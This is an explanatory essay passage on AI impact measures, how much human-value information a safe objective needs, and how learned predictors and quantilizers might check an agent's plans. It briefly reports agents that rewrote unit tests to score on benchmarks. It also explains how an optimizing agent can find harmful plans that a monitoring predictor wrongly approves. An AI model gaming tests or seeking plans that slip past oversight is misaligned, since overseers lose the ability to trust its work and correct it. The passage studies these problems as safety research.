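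Yudkowsky's fallback is to let people list the permitted consequences of each task. Once they have specified that a cancer cure is allowed to make patients feel healthier and leave more people alive using more resources, the AI can minimize all other effects. The list might be short, but people would have to write down what they want.

In the discussion of *Low impact*, a commenter questioned whether the AI would need a separate impact measure, since an AI that can learn the concept of a big change can use it to predict which changes people will consider important. If 1% of big changes matter, its predictions should be at least as good as giving every big change a 1% chance of mattering, and they can improve as it learns more about people. Yudkowsky feared that a category learned this way would fail in some strange case its designers didn't understand. He said he would worry a lot less if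 he knew of a simple, trainable concept that covered everything an AI shouldn't do, still allowed the most valuable actions and didn't break down under a powerful search.

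## How much value information would be enough

In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, Armstrong argues that even if an impact measure needs some information about values, its designer doesn't have to supply all of it. Somebody must choose which features of the world a low-impact AI should leave alone, but he calls this "strictly easier" than writing a utility function that an AI could safely maximize. His evidence is that people disagree enormously about morality but much less about what a low-impact agent should do. Nearly everyone, whatever their politics or culture, would tell a robot not to smash vases needlessly and not to worry about convection currents.

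Identifying the changes people object to can't be harder than specifying their complete utility function, because anyone who had the function could work out those changes from it. Designers can also skip many disputes about values, because people who want different things often object to the same changes. Someone who would spend a fortune on cathedrals and someone who would spend it on hospitals would both object if a robot burned the money.

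But something people agree on can still take a long description. Nearly everyone can recognize a face, but for decades nobody could write down rules for doing it. People also agree less about stranger cases, such as whether a robot clearing a field should spare the insects, or whether a frozen embryo matters as much as a patient. So Armstrong's argument shows that the necessary part of human values is smaller and less controversial than the whole, but not that it is small.

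Krakovna is less sure that this would be easier than value learning. On AXRP she concedes that putting human preferences into the description of the world, or into the weights on different options, might be no easier than value learning in general. She suggests that one advantage is that people could inspect the result, since the low-impact part of the objective would be separate from the rest. A designer might also ask people how different two outcomes are, which is an easier question than which one is better.

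Yudkowsky's fallback, a list of permitted effects for each task, requires even less information about values in advance. The AI shows the operators any other large effects that remain, and they supply the rest of the information case by case. This works only if the dangerous cases are among those the AI shows them.

### Big changes and important changes

In a comment on *Low impact*, Christiano doubted that an AI able to recognize big changes needed a separate impact measure. He proposed an agent that avoids changing a variable if it predicts that a person, when asked, would call the change problematic.

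Suppose an agent foresees 1,000 big changes, of which 10 are important. If it gives each a 1% chance of being important, it treats them all alike, as an impact measure would. Anything more it learns about people should help it tell which ones are important. An agent that predicted this poorly would be unsure about many variables, and if it handled that uncertainty cautiously, it would avoid changing any of them.

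He had practical reasons too. Learning had a better track record than working things out by hand, and a learned predictor would fit into existing AI systems without a redesign. He also doubted that low impact would ever have a clean definition, given the problems that Yudkowsky himself had listed.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons for still wanting to understand low impact explicitly. First, he expected the first powerful AI systems to be limited, and thought their makers would not want them to be so intelligent that all learning could be taken for granted. Second, if low impact has a simple core, people who understood it would know what the AI had learned. Without that understanding, the learned category might fail when the AI's options next expand, much as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier. He thought safety systems that were generalized from labelled data and that nobody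 understood would almost certainly end in disaster.

Christiano asked which of two worries lay behind this. The first was that a learned measure might hold up worse in radically new situations than one people could define. The second was that the learner could have used the cautious rule about big changes, but might instead settle on a rule that performed better in simple training environments and generalized worse. The new situation he had in mind was the move from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter agent with cleverer plans, which might be partly designed to look harmless.

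The second worry shows that his argument needs care, because a good learner is only sure to do at least as well as the flat 1% rule on average, over cases like the ones it trained on. It can do worse in a particular case. For example, it might give 900 of the 1,000 changes almost no chance of being important and be wrong about one, which the flat rule would have kept on the list.

The flat rule is also weakened by the limit on human checking that Yudkowsky raised. His ten checkers make 440 checks a day in total, so with 1,000 items in no useful order, they would miss more than half on the first day. If the AI waited and nothing new joined the list, they would reach a catastrophe ranked 1,000th on the third day with quick checks, or on the 25th day if only a detailed check would reveal the danger.

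The limit also restricts how much the checkers can teach the AI. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so they supply at most 440 bits a day. At that rate, they would need about fifteen years to supply the 2.4 million bits in a compressed novel of 300,000 bytes. The operators can fill a few gaps in what the AI knows about values, but the AI has to get most of that knowledge from somewhere else.

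### A world that people have already shaped

Another source of information about human values is the robot's surroundings, which people have spent a long time arranging to suit themselves. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) tried to infer people's preferences from that arrangement.

Suppose a vase stands in the middle of a busy room. If people didn't care about it and knocked it over on half of all crossings, it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of still standing after ten crossings. If they did care, they would walk around it, and it would almost certainly still be standing. A robot that finds the vase intact therefore has strong evidence that people want it intact, even if nobody has told the robot so. The room's air currents are in whatever state people happened to leave them, which is no evidence that anybody wants them that way.

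Shah and colleagues built a method on this idea. It starts with many possible sets of preferences for Alice, the person who used the room before the robot arrived, and estimates how likely each set was to produce the room's current state. It then adds the most likely set to the robot's task. They compared the method with three alternatives in small gridworlds: no penalty, a penalty on any change to the room's features, and relative reachability, Krakovna's measure of lost options.

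| What the robot should do | No penalty | Penalty on change | Relative reachability | Preferences inferred from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk around a vase | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Avoid stepping on a moving toy train | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Pick apples without being told to | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Use up a battery to keep the train running, without being told to | fails | fails | fails | passes |
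| Walk around a vase that Alice never went near | fails | passes | passes | fails |

The battery room tests usefulness. Both penalties count against putting a battery in the train, because doing so is irreversible. The inferring robot sees that one battery is gone and the train is still running, and concludes that Alice wanted the train to run. It also concludes that she dislikes batteries, because wanting to get rid of them would explain the room almost as well.

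In the last room, Alice's route never took her near the vase, so the vase was equally likely to be intact whether or not she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the researchers didn't tell the robot where Alice had started, it had to consider routes that passed the vase, so it walked around the vase.

One result supports Armstrong's claim that the part of human values needed for low impact is easier to get. The robot has to assume how long Alice had been in the room. At least in these tests, when it assumed too long a time, it underestimated how much she wanted apples, since she could have picked many more, but it still worked out correctly what it shouldn't break.

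The researchers gave the robot the rules of its world and a list of features that included the number of broken vases, so this description already contained some information about values. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and simulated backwards from the observed state. The new method performed fairly well in simulated robot bodies using a few snapshots, for example by inferring how a running "cheetah" must have moved. But the paper found that such snapshots can't completely replace direct information about the reward.

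Some preferences also can't be inferred this way. People want oxygen in the air, but they didn't put it there, so its presence isn't evidence of what Alice was trying to do. A measure that compares the world with how it would be under the null action protects the oxygen anyway, because removing it would be a large change. Shah and colleagues think inaction is such an appealing baseline because the world already suits people, so acting is more likely than doing nothing to make it worse.

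Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, turn this observation into a definition. *Baseline value* is the value, by human standards, of the future in which nobody deploys the AI. *Orthogonal value* is the value of a future that has nothing to do with human preferences. More exactly, it is a future drawn from the simplest probability distribution that is independent of those preferences, where "simplest" means that the shortest computer program describes it. An AI's performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

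V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

When η is 0, catastrophe includes any outcome worse than not deploying the AI, such as a robot knocking over a single vase. When η is 1, the AI must have undone everything that made the world better for people than an arbitrary one. In the paper's gridworld example, people have already moved the world near its best square and keep moving it closer. Baseline value there is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the good starting position and the rest from further human effort. Orthogonal value is 0, so an AI that achieved 3.9 would be halfway to complete catastrophe, even though that value is positive.

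They use the game Minecraft to explain why orthogonal value is so low. In their example, someone has spent years building a city in a world of a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block. A Python program that fills every cell at random needs about a dozen symbols, and so does one that fills every cell with air. Neither produces a park or a cathedral, and a program that did would have to describe one. The argument isn't a proof, because somebody could invent a programming language in which one symbol stood for the finished city, but it seems safe for the languages people actually use.

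"Leave the city as it would have been without you" is also a very short instruction, and it does pick out the city. It can be short because the city already exists, just as a library visitor can point at a novel without having read it. A comparison with the null action therefore uses human values without stating them. The measure still counts as value-agnostic, since its designers can know nothing about what people want, but it protects people because they, and evolution before them, have already shaped the world it uses as a baseline.

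However, the null action specifies only which world the AI should stay close to, not which departures from it matter, so a measure can still saturate. Using it as the baseline also preserves whatever is wrong with the present. If an asteroid is on its way, for example, the baseline includes the collision. The null action would be less useful in a world that machines had arranged for their own purposes, because staying close to that world would preserve the machines' purposes instead of ours.

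### Objectives that mention only a few things

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much an objective can leave out. It models a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one feature far enough means lowering another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, a robot that keeps optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off. Roughly, the conditions are that every sufficiently large change is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted feature can fall very low.

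Their example is a system that recommends content online. People care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and overall value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The starting values in the table below are invented, and the rest are calculated from the formula.

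| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Maximize revenue and engagement | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| The same, keeping the others fixed | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The third row illustrates an encouraging result for impact measures. If the robot keeps every unmentioned feature exactly where it was, any gain on its partial objective is a real gain for people. People gain even more if they can change the objective as they go. At each step, they name only the two features they would currently gain most and least from raising, relative to the resources each requires. The robot trades these two off and leaves the rest alone. Starting from 18, the total rises to 19.49 after one step and 19.97 after two, and it converges to the best possible outcome.

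So information about two features at a time can be enough if the objective weighs those features exactly as people do and the robot keeps all the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that the second condition is hard to meet when there are a great many other features and nobody has a list of them. The guarantee would still hold if the robot kept everything else in the world fixed, including things nobody cares about, but then the robot could hardly move, for the same reasons that the simplest bounds failed. The theorem shows how valuable a working impact measure would be, but it assumes that one is already available.

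Weighing features correctly matters even when an agent cares about every feature people care about, in the right direction. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such agents when they trade features off differently than people do. For example, a restaurant's AI might aim both to serve many meals and to satisfy customers. If it puts too little weight on satisfaction, it buys the cheapest ingredients and serves as many bad meals as it can. More generally, at least one objective that rewards every feature leads to the outcome people like least among all those in which no feature could improve without another getting worse.

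Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* takes a different route and keeps the list of values very short. The agent has five objectives, in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, have a low impact, and do the task. The low-impact part is a version of attainable utility preservation, whose auxiliary goals can include things like keeping the power supply on. The weights on the five objectives have to satisfy several inequalities. The one that puts low impact above the task is

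α₄ > (2B/c) × α₅,

where α₄ is the weight on low impact, α₅ is the weight on the task, task scores run from −B to B, and c is the smallest penalty an action with real impact can receive. If B is 1 and c is 0.1, low impact needs more than 20 times the task's weight, and weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all the conditions. If c is 0.001, the ratio has to be above 2,000.

Nayebi proves that in a one-step game, the best strategy for such an agent is always to wait for approval, say only true things and leave the off-switch alone. If the agent learns its objectives slightly wrong or plans imperfectly, the chance of a violation in this game grows at most in proportion to the error. Another theorem covers agents that act over many steps and create other agents.

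None of the five objectives describes what makes a human life go well. A person supplies that information by approving or refusing each action. Nayebi shows that an agent can accept correction perfectly and still do harm on average. The proof that people benefit assumes they switch the agent off whenever its plan would leave them worse off. This assumption is reasonable when someone has time to look at each plan and can understand it. It is much harder to satisfy for Yudkowsky's ten checkers, or for anyone judging plans they couldn't have thought of themselves.

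### A lower bound, and what it leaves out

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy had already tried to calculate how much information a safe objective must contain, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They consider an extremely capable AI that maximizes a fixed objective, which scores only outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. If the AI is to stay above a safety threshold T, the number of bits that its objective contains about human preferences must be at least

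(1/p) × D(T ‖ q).

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The number q is roughly how well people would do if the AI maximized an objective unrelated to their preferences. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability T and the other with probability q. The factor 1/p is needed because the first safe outcome the AI knows about may be out of reach, in which case it needs to know about another.

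With T at 0.5 and q at 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is about the size of the compressed novel and would be easy to supply. According to the paper, realistic numbers are likely to be vastly larger. In its example of an AI that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

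These estimates depend on the very strong assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An AI that learned that people would hate for one city to flood would have no idea how they would feel about a flood in another. A second theorem assumes that the AI generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but the groups are still independent. If human values have the generative structure that De Font-Reaulx describes, an AI could learn a modest number of principles and work out the rest of people's values from them, but the theorem doesn't provide an estimate of how many bits that would take.

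The theorem also doesn't cover the kind of objective this approach relies on. It requires the objective to be independent of the AI's environment once human preferences are given. A penalty for departing from the null action depends on the environment, because the AI has to discover what would have happened if it had taken the null action. This can make a big difference. In the Minecraft example, an objective written in advance would have to describe the city, while a comparison with the null action only has to refer to it.

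The paper's other main result, called Goldilocks' Law, is closer to an impact measure. In it, the AI has an incentive to stay close to a default way of behaving that uses no information about the world or about human preferences. For any amount of information about preferences, however small, some combination of objective and incentive strength leaves people better off than the default behaviour alone. This requires only that some equally uninformed defaults turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain, which could be tiny. But it implies that no fixed number of bits is enough for every AI. A strongly optimizing AI may need far more bits than a weakly optimizing one, which can be useful with a few.

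### Predicting judgements and acting on them

When Christiano proposed an agent that predicts what people would call problematic, no such predictor existed. Language models now do this well in ordinary cases, as they do with the two hormones. That considerably strengthens his side of the argument, since Yudkowsky had expected limited systems that couldn't learn such things reliably.

A language model could therefore do much of what earlier designs left to people. It could suggest which variables to measure, list the permitted effects for each task, and put the operators' list into a sensible order. If it did this before the AI started planning, people could check and correct the results, so the measure would be inspectable, as Krakovna wanted. But some of the missing information is specific to one person or situation. A model can't tell from its training that a particular bucket contains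 the water from a widow's husband's last bath, so it would have to ask her.

Knowing what people would mind is also different from acting on it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* mentions recent reports of agents that modified unit tests, the small checks that show whether a program works, to score better on benchmarks. A model that can write the program can presumably also predict that its user doesn't want the tests rewritten. More knowledge about values wouldn't help if the agent's training rewarded only passing the tests. To measure this gap, researchers could give an agent ordinary tasks, record every unrequested change, and separately ask the same model whether the user would mind each one. Changes the model predicts the user would mind are failures of motivation, and those it wrongly expects the user to accept are failures of knowledge.

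The obvious remedy, putting the model's predictions into the agent's objective or using them to veto plans, gives the agent a reason to find plans that the model misjudges. Suppose the model wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and its errors are independent. If the agent comes up with 10 harmful plans, there is a 1% chance that the model approves at least one. If it comes up with 10,000, the chance is 99.995%. Christiano described this move from dumb plans to clever ones. A model can look excellent in tests that involve only dumb plans.

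A predictor can be almost perfect and still have this problem. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches, which an AI can set in four ways. One setting makes two trains crash. The AI's values match people's for the other three settings, but it gives the crash the highest score. With 20 switches there would be 1,048,576 settings, and an AI that misjudged only one would agree with people about 99.9999% of the time. If that one were the worst setting and the AI scored it highest, a perfect optimizer would choose it. Cross and colleagues prove that whenever people regard no outcome as perfect, any error tolerance that allows one misjudged outcome also allows a catastrophic set of values. The proof shows only that such values exist, and they don't address how often training would produce them. Giving the top score to the worst possible outcome while judging all the others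 correctly doesn't seem like a natural mistake for a learner to make.

Their suggested remedy is to optimize less. A *quantilizer*, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of plans instead of taking the best one. If it picks from the top 1% of plans that some ordinary source would produce, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under that source. So if one plan in a billion is a catastrophe that the predictor mistakenly scores highly, the quantilizer has a chance of at most one in ten million of picking such a plan each time it chooses, while an agent that always took the top-scoring plan might pick one every time. Over a million choices, the quantilizer's risk could still reach about 10%. An ordinary source may also never produce a plan that cures a disease.

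A value-free impact measure could serve as a second check, with a limit loose enough to avoid most false alarms. The predictor would cover the vase and hormone cases, and the measure would block any plan that greatly changed population or electricity use, even if the predictor rated it acceptable. A harmful plan could still pass both checks if it changed few of the measured variables and the predictor rated it harmless. For example, a plan might slowly leave people healthy and busy but unable to enjoy anything.
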